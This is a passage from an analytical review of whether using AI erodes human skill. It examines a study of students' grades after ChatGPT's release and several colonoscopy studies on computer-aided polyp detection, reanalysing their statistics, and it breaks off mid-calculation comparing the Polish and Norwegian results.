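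Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026), in *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, used records from an Israeli university to compare two groups of students. Both had taken first-year courses graded largely on presentations and work done at home, one group before ChatGPT's release and the other after it. In second-year courses graded almost entirely on in-class exams and laboratory work, the later group scored about 0.5 points lower out of 100. The 95% interval runs from about −1.2 to +0.2, so the difference could easily be chance.

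Adjusting for the type of course removed nearly all of the 9.2-point difference, which shows how easily a change in the courses students take can look like a loss of learning. Hausman and colleagues conclude that early experience with AI undermines basic skills, but the adjusted result does not support a claim that strong.

The study could also have missed a loss. Hausman and colleagues count everyone who took those first-year courses after ChatGPT's release as having experience with AI, whether or not they used it. Their estimates for 2022–23 imply that only about 28% did. If only those students lost anything, they could have lost up to about four points each. Where lecturers grade students relative to their classmates, a whole year group could also learn less without its average grade changing.

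### Why the Chinese losses are so much larger

Strömberg and colleagues say their 20% loss is similar to the 17% loss in the Turkish school trial. Comparing the percentages is misleading, because the Turkish pupils' scores were so low that 17% was only about five percentage points. In mathematics, the loss was 0.84 standard deviations in China and 0.19 in Turkey. The fall on American placement tests was roughly 0.16 standard deviations, but that average includes students who didn't use AI.

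A larger loss is plausible after months of use. The Turkish trial lasted only four sessions, while the Chinese students could use AI for every subject, week after week. A student who hasn't understood one chapter will find the next one harder. The Chinese students also decided how much time to spend, unlike the Middlebury students, who learned more with AI.

Long use doesn't always lower exam results, though. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) reports that in a university course on mathematical proof, students given earlier access to an AI tutor did better on homework during that period, but there was no statistically significant difference in their scores on two midterm exams. That tutor was built for teaching, whereas the Chinese students mostly used general chatbots that would give them answers.

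Even so, missed homework alone doesn't easily explain a 20-point loss. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI users spent two to three fewer hours a week on homework, out of 42 to 44 hours of total study. In September 2022, the standard deviation of students' average exam scores was about 10 points, so a 20-point fall would put an average student close to the bottom of the year group. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that these students also used AI for smaller assignments, and that skipping practice led them to learn less in class. Both are possible, but the records don't show either directly.

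Most of the loss on the monthly exams probably came from students not learning the material, because those exams cover recent lessons. The entrance exams also test material from earlier years, much of which students had learned before they started using AI. Strömberg and colleagues found that recent users had only small losses on the entrance exams, which they attribute to earlier learning being unaffected. If AI had quickly eroded existing skills, these students should have done badly on the older material too.

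## The Polish study of endoscopists

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported that Polish endoscopists' adenoma detection rate (ADR) without AI fell after they began using AI. The 19 endoscopists worked at four clinics, had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

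### What an endoscopist looks for

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly draws it back while inspecting the lining on a monitor. The endoscopist looks for polyps (growths on the lining) and removes any that could become cancer, such as adenomas. Adenomas can be only a few millimetres across, and a polyp may be recognisable in just a few of the roughly 50,000 video frames.

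The endoscopist has to bring the whole lining into view, including the areas behind folds, and notice any polyps. CADe helps only with noticing them, by drawing boxes on the live video. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) found in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* that one such system marked polyps a median of 1.16 seconds after they came into view, while people took 2.97 seconds to press a button. The system also drew boxes around normal lining, so the endoscopist has to judge each box.

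Clinics track ADR because patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But ADR measures skill only indirectly, since nobody knows how many adenomas an endoscopist has missed. It can fall because endoscopists overlook more adenomas or because fewer of their patients have any.

A patient with one tiny adenoma also counts the same toward ADR as a patient with five large ones. Advanced adenomas, which are large or look closer to becoming cancer, matter more. Patients of endoscopists who find few of these later develop more cancers, even if the endoscopists' ADR is adequate, according to *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*.

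### AI switched on and off by date

The four clinics were taking part in ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in bowel cancer screening. They installed an Olympus CADe system between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the system was on, and endoscopists had no say.

Budzyń and colleagues reviewed records of diagnostic colonoscopies, done for reasons such as symptoms, earlier findings or a positive stool test. They compared roughly three months before the AI was installed with three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the AI arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it, and any endoscopist who had not worked in both periods.

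Randomising by date makes the AI days and the non-AI days after the installation fairly comparable. It doesn't help with the study's main comparison, which is between colonoscopies done without AI before and after the installation. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear from the article whether the randomisation covered all the later colonoscopies without AI. The study has a score from before AI (B) and an unaided score from afterwards (U), but no never-assisted group (C) at other clinics that winter.

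| Colonoscopies without AI | Before installation | After installation |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found (ADR) | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancer found | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) |

ADR fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), about a fifth of its earlier level. Budzyń and colleagues then adjusted for patients' age and sex and for alarm symptoms such as bleeding. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the installation (odds ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.89).

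The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy also fell by about a fifth, but the change was not statistically significant. The lack of significance is not evidence against the fall in ADR. A few patients have many adenomas, so counts vary more than yes-or-no results, and the same proportional change is harder to establish.

Among patients with at least one adenoma, endoscopists found an average of 1.9 in both periods. Endoscopists who miss more adenomas will usually miss some in patients who have several, so the unchanged average fits a change in patients slightly better than a loss of vigilance. However, the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish between the two explanations.

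The detection rate for advanced adenomas hardly changed, which is reassuring, but they are rare, so the 95% interval allows for a rise or fall of about half the original rate. If the endoscopists did miss more adenomas, most of the additional ones were probably small, and *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that nobody yet knows whether finding more very small polyps reduces deaths. A real six-point fall in ADR might therefore do patients little harm.

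### Detection was lower even with AI on

After the AI was installed, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 colonoscopies they did with it, compared with 22.4% of those they did without it in the same months. Both rates were below the 28.4% from before the installation.

This is odd, because CADe usually raises ADR. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which ADR was 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without it, a ratio of 1.21. At that ratio, switching on the AI should have raised the Polish rate from 28.4% to about 34%, given the same endoscopists and similar patients.

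One explanation is that fewer of the later patients had adenomas. Without AI, the endoscopists would then have found adenomas in about 22% of them even if they had never used it, and the AI raised that to 25%, a fairly normal improvement. Another is that the endoscopists themselves became worse at finding adenomas, and the AI made up half the loss when they used it. The data can't rule out either explanation. The differences between 25.3% and the other two rates could also be due to chance.

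The explanation based on patients is simpler. For a loss of skill to explain the results, very experienced endoscopists would have had to decline so much within about three months that they did worse with an AI pointing out polyps than they used to do alone.

### What age can and can't explain

The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas become much more common with age. Across both periods, ADR was 14.8% in patients under 60 and 35.6% in patients aged 60 or over, a difference of 20.8 points. The expected change in ADR from age alone is

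change in ADR = change in the share of older patients × 20.8 points

If the share of older patients dropped by 10 percentage points, ADR would fall by about 2 points. To explain the whole 6.0-point fall in ADR, the share would have to drop by 6.0 / 20.8, or about 29 percentage points. The small change in median age suggests a much smaller drop. A drop from 56% to 48%, for example, would fit the published total and explain only 1.7 points of the fall.

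The other measured differences don't explain the fall in ADR either. Men made up 38.0% of patients before and 45.4% after, which should have raised ADR by about half a point, because men have more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the greater use of sedation should also have raised it, but in their data ADR was almost the same with sedation (25.9%) as without (25.1%).

Statistical adjustment barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69. But it could only account for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. It also treated a patient of 61 the same as a patient of 85.

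### A suspended screening programme

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the later period. Budzyń and colleagues explain that this allowed the clinics to take more diagnostic patients from the waiting list. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 before the installation to 1,382 after it.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have left endoscopists tired or short of time. That is possible, but the figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies. If these replaced screening colonoscopies, the endoscopists' total workload may have changed much less.

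The change in patients is harder to dismiss. Suppose the clinics kept seeing the same kind of patients as before, and the additional 587 came from the waiting list and were spread evenly over AI and non-AI days. The waiting-list patients would then need an ADR of about 14% to bring the average down from 28.4% to 22.4%. That is half the usual rate, and age could explain only part of the difference. But if the true fall was near the smallest value in its 95% interval, an ADR of about 25% in the new patients would be enough. Less urgent cases could plausibly have had that rate, but nobody compared the two kinds of patient.

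*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, also lists seasonal variation and trends over time as possible explanations. The Polish study compared autumn with winter in a single year, so it can't show whether ADR at these clinics normally drops in winter.

Budzyń and colleagues also had no record of how long endoscopists took to withdraw the tube. Endoscopists who inspect the lining for longer tend to find more adenomas, so hurrying could lower ADR without any loss of skill. Even if the records had shown faster inspections, they might not have revealed the reason, since either a full waiting room or a habit of trusting the AI can make an endoscopist hurry.

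### Regression to the mean

ADR fell at all four clinics, but by very different amounts. The article numbers them without saying which is which.

| Clinic | ADR before | ADR after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |

*Regression to the mean* is a simpler explanation for this pattern than AI doing the most harm to the best endoscopists. A clinic's ADR over three months depends partly on luck, such as how many patients with adenomas come in. With about 200 colonoscopies per clinic, luck can easily move the rate by three points or more. A clinic with an unusually high rate has probably had good luck as well as good endoscopists. That luck is unlikely to repeat, so the clinic's next rate will tend to be lower even if nothing else changes.

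Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also suggest that clinics with low rates have less room to fall.

Regression to the mean explains the differences between clinics better than it explains the overall fall. Rates should tend to rise at clinics where they start unusually low, but here they fell slightly at those clinics too. Most of the endoscopists also had lower rates afterwards, and only four had higher ones. Something probably affected all the clinics, but this pattern doesn't distinguish the AI from the suspension of screening, because both affected every clinic.

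The results for male and female endoscopists follow the same pattern. ADR fell to 22.4% in both groups, from 37.5% for the five women and 25.2% for the fourteen men. The men's drop of 2.9 points could easily be due to chance. The women did only about a quarter of the colonoscopies but account for about two-thirds of the overall fall.

The result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The statistical model, as Budzyń and colleagues describe it, let endoscopists start at different levels but assumed that AI affected them all equally. If the effect varies widely from person to person, the 1,443 colonoscopies provide less information than their number implies, because only 19 people performed them.

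### How AI might change the way endoscopists look

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists came to rely on the AI and were then less motivated and less focused without it. Although the article's title uses the word "deskilling", this would be a change in effort or attention rather than the loss of an ability, and an endoscopist might recover from it quickly.

Their best evidence for this mechanism is the eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues. Thirteen physicians and eight nurses watched 29 short colonoscopy videos twice, three weeks apart, once with CADe and once without. For the 17 people whose eyes the researchers could track, the gaze typically travelled 249 cm per video without CADe and 233 cm with it. The distance fell more, from 369 to 330 cm, in videos with no polyps, where people had to keep searching. Troya and colleagues suspect people were waiting for a box to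 appear.

The endoscopists typically found 16 of the 17 polyps both with and without CADe, and about as quickly, even though their eye movements were shorter with it. They mistook normal lining for a polyp more often with CADe, typically six times instead of four.

It isn't clear that less eye movement is bad. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* found that endoscopists detect adenomas better when their gaze moves slowly, because they can miss a small one if their eyes jump past it. Where they look also matters. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a trial in which an eye-tracking system guided endoscopists to look towards the edges of the screen. ADR was 53.3% with guidance and 39.2% without it, although inspection took about the same time. CADe could do harm if it keeps endoscopists'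 eyes near the centre, but total eye travel doesn't show where they look.

Another possible mechanism, from mammography, is the safety-net effect. Radiologists who use computer-aided detection on breast X-rays first search an image unaided, then search again with suspicious areas marked. Knowing the marks are coming could make the first search less thorough. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues tested this in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (2019) with 52 non-experts. Each searched 100 artificial images for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, with and without computer marks. When people expected marks, they looked at less of the image before the marks appeared.

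Budzyń and colleagues describe this experiment as showing that physicians detected significantly less when they expected AI support, but its participants were not physicians and did not detect significantly less. They found more of the targets the computer had marked with computer marks than without, and about as many of those it had missed. Their first search was less thorough, but the experiment does not show that this made them miss more.

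In both experiments, participants had the AI or knew it was coming. On non-AI days in Poland, the endoscopists had no boxes to rely on. These mechanisms can explain the fall only if the endoscopists kept the same habits on those days. That could happen when AI and non-AI days alternate, but neither experiment tested it.

Osmani questions whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the endoscopists may have changed their habits instead. The number of colonoscopies supports that doubt. The 734 with AI come to about 39 per endoscopist, plus some of the early ones that the study left out and any screening colonoscopies. Each endoscopist had done thousands without AI, so these few gave them very little opportunity to forget how to spot a polyp.

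### Skill lost or moved elsewhere

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted that AI had caused the fall but questioned whether it was a loss. Their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, has the same title as the article. They propose that clinicians practise a task less once a tool reliably does it, and turn their attention to other tasks. An endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps might spend more effort on exposing the whole lining or judging which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to the use of calculators and autopilot.

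Van de Sande and colleagues go too far when they write that the Polish study shows skill reallocation already happening, though the idea is a reasonable way to think about a tool that is always available. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure how well endoscopists exposed the lining or judged growths. Better exposure should have raised ADR with AI, but that rate was lower than the rate before AI.

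Reallocation also doesn't remove the need for endoscopists who can work without AI. A patient who comes in on a day without AI needs someone to notice the polyp, even if the endoscopist has become better at something else. Van de Sande and colleagues accept this and say reallocation becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need without AI. They recommend that hospitals track results with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off.

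It is hard to say whether an ADR of 22.4% is good enough. Zhou points out that the target for American endoscopists is 35%, while Poland has no target. The Polish endoscopists were below 35% even before they had AI, but about a quarter of their patients were 45 or younger, so the American target isn't a fair standard for them.

In another letter, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest that ADR may miss part of the problem because it leaves out sessile serrated lesions, growths that look different from ordinary adenomas and can also lead to cancer. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that any loss could be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort, but add that this too needs testing in a trial. Levartovsky and Kopylov also worry that trainees who learn with AI may never develop a good search pattern. The Polish study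 can't test that, because all 19 endoscopists had finished their training.

### Did weakened controls flatter AI?

Budzyń and colleagues use their result to question the trials that made CADe popular. Those trials compare colonoscopies done with AI to colonoscopies done without it. If the same endoscopists do both, and using AI makes them worse without it, the group without AI will do worse than endoscopists who have never used AI, so the trial will exaggerate AI's benefit.

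In the Polish data, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%. This was 2.9 percentage points higher than in colonoscopies done without AI during the same months (22.4%), but 3.1 points lower than in the months before the AI was introduced (28.4%). A trial that began on the day of installation would have shown only the apparent gain.

The argument is sound as a warning, but it depends on AI having caused the fall. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the comparison with the earlier months is misleading, and the 2.9-point gain measured within the same months is a fair estimate of what AI adds.

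Zhou is also sceptical, because the argument applies only if the endoscopists in the comparison group had used AI, which has to be checked for each trial. In the meta-analysis Zhou cites, AI raised ADR by 8 points. A decline in the comparison group's skill could explain the whole gain only if their unaided ADR fell by 8 points during the trials, which is more than it fell in Poland. It is more plausible that such a decline explains part of the gain. Researchers could test for a decline by comparing each endoscopist's ADR before a trial with their later ADR without AI, as long as the patients stay similar.

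In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori note that many observational studies have found no benefit from CADe. Zhou's hospital at Stanford tried it for three months and saw an ADR of 40.1% with the system and 41.8% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Weakened controls might help explain why CADe looks better in randomised trials than in everyday use, but patients and working habits also differ between the two. ACCEPT's controls could be weakened too, since its Polish endoscopists work both with and without AI. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* described that trial as still under way in February 2026.

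### From a finding to a hypothesis

The Hospitalist reported that when the article came out, Budzyń and Romańczyk said they had not expected "the extent and consistency" of the drop "after long-term AI use". The clinics had used AI for only about three months. By December 2025, in their reply to the letters, they described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect was real.

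The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* cites the fall in ADR as evidence that routine AI use can reduce vigilance and detection skills, even among experts. But Budzyń and colleagues did not measure vigilance, and a lower ADR is evidence of lower skill only if the patients in the two periods were comparable.

An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results of a Japanese study reassuring. Mori, one of the researchers behind the Polish study, has since worked on a prospective trial in Norway that included endoscopists with different levels of experience. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial.

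## Colonoscopy studies that found no loss of skill

Pedersen and colleagues designed their Norwegian trial to study the withdrawal of AI. Each endoscopist, at a university hospital, a local hospital or a busy outpatient practice, performed colonoscopies before having CADe, while using it, and after it was withdrawn. The target was at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Thirteen endoscopists completed all three phases between November 2021 and June 2025, performing 5,013 colonoscopies in total.

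### Before, during and after CADe

Seven of the endoscopists were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the trial began, and the other six had done more than 1,000. Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national registry uses this measure instead of ADR because it doesn't require a laboratory report. The endoscopist judges a polyp's size by comparing it with the forceps or wire snare.

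| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Inexperienced | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Before CADe | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) |
| With CADe | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) |
| After CADe | 173 of 476 (36.3%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) |
| Odds ratio, after against before | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

CADe helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it (odds ratio 1.43, 95% interval 1.11 to 1.84), but the improvement did not last after it was withdrawn, contrary to Pedersen and colleagues' prediction. CADe made no measurable difference to the experienced endoscopists, though Pedersen and colleagues had expected it to help them too. Neither group was clearly better or worse after using CADe than before.

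The intervals still don't rule out a loss. At their lower ends, the inexperienced endoscopists would have fallen from 31.9% to about 27% and the experienced ones from 28.3% to about 23%, roughly five percentage points in each case. Pedersen and colleagues evidently think five points matters, since they planned the trial to detect an improvement of that size.

The trial's planned sample was also too small. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. The standard formula gives about 1,370 for that chance, and with 688 the chance is about 50%.

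### Trainees with few final cases

The inexperienced group's rate seems to have risen from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the odds ratio is only 1.03. This is because three of the seven endoscopists did very few colonoscopies in the final phase (14, 17 and 25), and those three had found fewer polyps from the start. The difference can be seen by adding up the published counts separately for those three and for the four who carried on.

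| Inexperienced endoscopists | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with at least 82 colonoscopies after CADe | 142 of 379 (37.5%) | 178 of 400 (44.5%) | 163 of 420 (38.8%) |
| Three with 25 or fewer after CADe | 74 of 299 (24.7%) | 79 of 251 (31.5%) | 10 of 56 (17.9%) |

Most of the apparent rise occurred because endoscopists with low detection rates dropped out of the average. The odds ratio doesn't have this problem because the statistical model accounts for each endoscopist's own level. Among the four who continued, the detection rate rose seven points with CADe and fell nearly six after its removal, returning to about where it started. The trial provides almost no evidence about the other three endoscopists' skill after CADe.

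Pedersen and colleagues also counted how many individual endoscopists changed. Among the inexperienced, three "deskilled", two stayed the same and two "upskilled". Among the experienced, three "deskilled" and three "upskilled". Two of the three inexperienced endoscopists who "deskilled" had 17 and 25 final colonoscopies. If the one with 17 had found a polyp in one more patient, that endoscopist's detection rate would have risen slightly instead of falling.

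A change in patients may have hidden a small loss of skill in the inexperienced group. That group's final-phase patients had a median age of 61, up from 56, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15% against 26%). Older patients have more polyps, and patients with that disease had fewer. The figure of 1.03 isn't adjusted for these differences, because Pedersen and colleagues included only factors that showed some effect when tested alone in their adjusted analysis, and the before-and-after comparison did not. In their data, five extra years of age went with 18% higher odds of finding a polyp. Adjusting for age could therefore bring 1.03 below 1, although slightly more of the later patients were women, and adjusting for that would raise the figure.

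The same check is reassuring for the experienced endoscopists. Their patients' median age was 59 both before and after. The share of patients who came for follow-up of earlier polyps or cancer dropped from 11.4% to 8.0%, and such patients had polyps about twice as often as those with symptoms. That drop alone would explain most of the 1.1-point fall.

### A fixed order and no comparison group

All the endoscopists went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of CADe can't be separated from anything else that changed over time. For the inexperienced endoscopists, the average colonoscopy after CADe came 17 months later than the average one before it. They were still learning, so 17 months of ordinary practice might have improved their performance. If so, a flat result would mean that they had missed out on that improvement, and detecting this would require a comparison group that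 never used CADe.

How much the endoscopists should have improved is uncertain. Pedersen et al. cite a study by Schult et al. in which trainees' ADR stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies, and another by Gianotti et al. in which it was still rising after 140. An endoscopist who joined the trial after 100 colonoscopies probably had more to gain than one who joined after 900. Time since joining the trial had no significant effect on detection in either group, which is some evidence that the endoscopists did not miss a large gain.

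### Experts who may not have relied on CADe

The experienced endoscopists found polyps slightly less often with CADe than before it. The drop came largely from one endoscopist, who did the most colonoscopies and whose rate fell from 28.6% to 20.5% with CADe on. Without that endoscopist, the group's rate rose from 28.1% to 29.3%, which is still hardly a benefit.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced endoscopists may have been less enthusiastic about CADe. Some endoscopists found the alert sound disturbing, and false alarms can be tiring. An endoscopist who pays little attention to the boxes keeps searching as before and loses nothing when they disappear. The result for this group may show only that CADe does no harm to people who ignore it.

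The four inexperienced endoscopists who continued are a better test of reliance, because CADe clearly changed what they found. After it was withdrawn, their detection returned to its earlier level rather than falling below it. But the sample is only four people, and with roughly 400 colonoscopies before and after, chance could hide a change of six or seven percentage points.

### Three years of alternating rooms in Yokohama

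In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists who kept using CADe. From January 2021 to December 2023, a hospital in Yokohama had CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The same endoscopists worked in both throughout. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), there were 53 endoscopists, none of them novices.

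Okumura and colleagues used *propensity score matching* to make the patients comparable. They estimated each patient's chance of being in the CADe group from age, sex, the reason for the colonoscopy and how clean the bowel was, then paired patients from the two groups whose chances were similar. Matching left 4,712 patients, 2,356 in each group. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a conference report of the same study, gives an ADR of 40.5% with CADe and 32.4% without it.

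Okumura and colleagues mainly studied how detection changed over time. They divided the endoscopists into high detectors, whose ADR was at least 25% before CADe was introduced, and low detectors, whose ADR was below 25%. In colonoscopies without CADe, the high detectors' learning curves accelerated, while the low detectors' curves did not change significantly. Okumura and colleagues conclude that unaided detection did not decline.

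### How cumulative summation works

They reached that conclusion with *cumulative summation*, or CUSUM, a running score that compares an endoscopist's results with a chosen standard. The score starts at zero. If the standard is an ADR of 25%, each colonoscopy without an adenoma adds 0.25, and each one with an adenoma subtracts 0.75. An endoscopist who finds adenomas in 25 of 100 patients ends at zero, because 75 × 0.25 − 25 × 0.75 = 0. A falling score means the endoscopist is finding adenomas in a larger share of patients than the standard requires.

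Misawa and colleagues tested the score in blocks of 50 colonoscopies. Over one block, it changes by 12.5 minus the number of patients with an adenoma. Here are two invented endoscopists over four blocks:

| Block of 50 | A finds | A's running score | B finds | B's running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 (24%) | +0.5 | 20 (40%) | −7.5 |
| 2 | 14 (28%) | −1.0 | 18 (36%) | −13.0 |
| 3 | 17 (34%) | −5.5 | 16 (32%) | −16.5 |
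| 4 | 19 (38%) | −12.0 | 15 (30%) | −19.0 |

A is improving and B is getting worse, but B has the better score at every point. B's decline shows only in the slope of its score, which falls by 7.5 in the first block and by 2.5 in the last. CUSUM is good at detecting when a surgeon or endoscopist has fallen below an acceptable standard, but it is less suited to showing that a good one has stayed as good as before.

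This matters because Misawa and colleagues base their finding for high detectors on a curve that lay below the line for acceptable performance. B's curve could also lie below that line. Okumura and colleagues describe an "accelerated" curve, which is better evidence because acceleration means the slope was getting steeper. The low detectors' curve stayed between the lines for acceptable and unacceptable performance. In most uses of CUSUM, a curve in that region is inconclusive, so it is weak support for the claim that the low detectors held steady.

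The curves are also based on a modest amount of data. The 53 endoscopists did 2,356 colonoscopies without CADe in three years, an average of about 44 each, which is less than one block. The curves presumably pool many endoscopists, so they might not show that some individuals got worse. If the colonoscopies were spread evenly over the three years, chance alone could shift the difference between the first year's ADR and the last year's by nearly five percentage points.

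Pedersen and colleagues add that endoscopists may improve over three years anyway. Nobody in the study worked entirely without CADe, so ordinary improvement could have offset a loss of skill. Regression to the mean slightly strengthens the result for high detectors, though, because some of them must have qualified through good luck, and their detection rates should have fallen even if CADe had no effect.

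The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the study team included developers of the CADe system, but still considers the results credible because of the balanced matching and objective measurements. It describes the Polish study less carefully, as finding a decline after CADe was withdrawn, especially among less experienced endoscopists. But the Polish clinics were still using CADe on other days, and all 19 endoscopists were experienced.

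### More cancers in the rooms without CADe

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that the Yokohama endoscopists found serious disease more often without CADe. The figures for invasive cancer were 1.8% without it and 0.7% with it (P = 0.001). Adenomas of 6 mm or more, and those with highly abnormal cells, were also more common without it. Henry and East suggest that CADe's boxes may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

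The Yokohama team's *Reply to Henry and East* gives the counts, which make the difference look smaller. Endoscopists found 31 cancers without CADe and 16 with it. But 31 of 2,356 patients is 1.3%, not the published 1.8%, so the published percentages are probably shares of all growths found, not patients. CADe finds many extra small growths, which lower the share that are cancers even if the number of cancers stays the same. Assuming one cancer per patient, the rates are 1.3% without CADe and 0.7% with it, with a p-value of about 0.03. The counts of high-grade adenomas, 79 and 72, are nearly equal.

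The team replies that the numbers are small and that the detection rate for advanced growths overall was similar, 4.7% without CADe and 4.1% with it. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so an endoscopist would be unlikely to need CADe's boxes to see one, or to miss one because of them. The team thinks it more likely that the patients differed in some way the matching didn't capture.

That is a reasonable defence of CADe, but it weakens the evidence on skill. If the rooms without CADe had sicker patients, those patients may also have had more adenomas, which would make unaided detection look better than it was. The team also suggests that skills learned with CADe may have carried over to the rooms without it, but this can't easily explain a difference between the rooms, because the same endoscopists worked in both.

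Henry and East's objection is about how well people work while AI is on. If they are right, a hospital that lost its CADe for a week might miss more small adenomas but find more cancers.

### Trainees who started with CADe

All the endoscopists in these studies had learned to do colonoscopies before they used CADe. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied people who used it from the start of their training. Six endoscopists trained in Kraków, three with CADe and three without, and each did at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. Orzeszko and colleagues then reviewed the records of each person's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI after training.

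| Unaided colonoscopies after training | Trained with CADe | Trained without CADe |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found (ADR) | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Sessile lesion found | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Advanced adenoma found | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Inspection time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

(Sessile lesions are flat growths that are easy to overlook. Inspection times were missing for 38% of patients.)

Unlike the others, this study has a comparison group that trained without AI and took the same test at the same career stage. People who worry about "never-skilling" would expect the opposite result. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the boxes worked like a second observer, and that trainees learned from them to inspect the bowel thoroughly. They think even false alarms may have helped, since a trainee has to look closely at the lining to dismiss one.

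The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is between two groups of only three endoscopists. The published interval for the difference in ADR, 2.9 to 7.6 points, was calculated as if the 6,000 patients were independent, although the result depends heavily on who examined them. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36%. If rates typically vary by about five points from one endoscopist to the next, the averages of two groups of three will often differ by four points by chance.

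The trainees were also not randomly assigned, and they had different mentors. A teacher who insists on slow, careful inspection could produce the same gap. Orzeszko and colleagues had no record of the trainees' ADR during training, which might have shown whether the CADe group was better from the start. They excluded colonoscopies the endoscopists did with CADe after training, so some endoscopists may have kept using CADe between the unaided procedures.

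In the Norwegian trial, which is only partly comparable, inexperienced endoscopists used CADe for an average of 93 colonoscopies, after doing at least 100 without it, and kept none of the benefit. The Kraków trainees did several hundred with CADe while they were forming their habits. More and earlier exposure might explain why they kept some of the benefit, but so might the choice of those six people.

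The *Reply to Henry and East* also cites a retrospective study by Takasu, Kogure and colleagues (2025) on the benefits and drawbacks of introducing AI into colonoscopy. The reply concludes that this study and those by Budzyń and colleagues and by Orzeszko and colleagues differ too much in length, participants and methods to settle the question.

### How far Poland and Norway disagree

The 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent because one observational study found a decline and one prospective trial found none. But similar effects can produce a statistically significant result in one study and a non-significant result in another, so the two estimates need to be compared directly.

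Experienced endoscopists had an odds ratio of 0.69 in Poland (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 in Norway (0.76 to 1.12). Odds ratios multiply rather than add, so the comparison uses their natural logarithms. The standard error of each logarithm is the width of its interval on that scale divided by 3.92:

- Poland: (ln 0.89 − ln 0.53) / 3.92 = 0.132
- Norway: (ln 1.12 − ln 0.76) / 3.92 = 0.099

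The difference between the two results, measured in standard errors, is

(ln 0.93 − ln 0.69) / √(0.132² + 0.099²) = 0.298 / 0.165 ≈ 1.8

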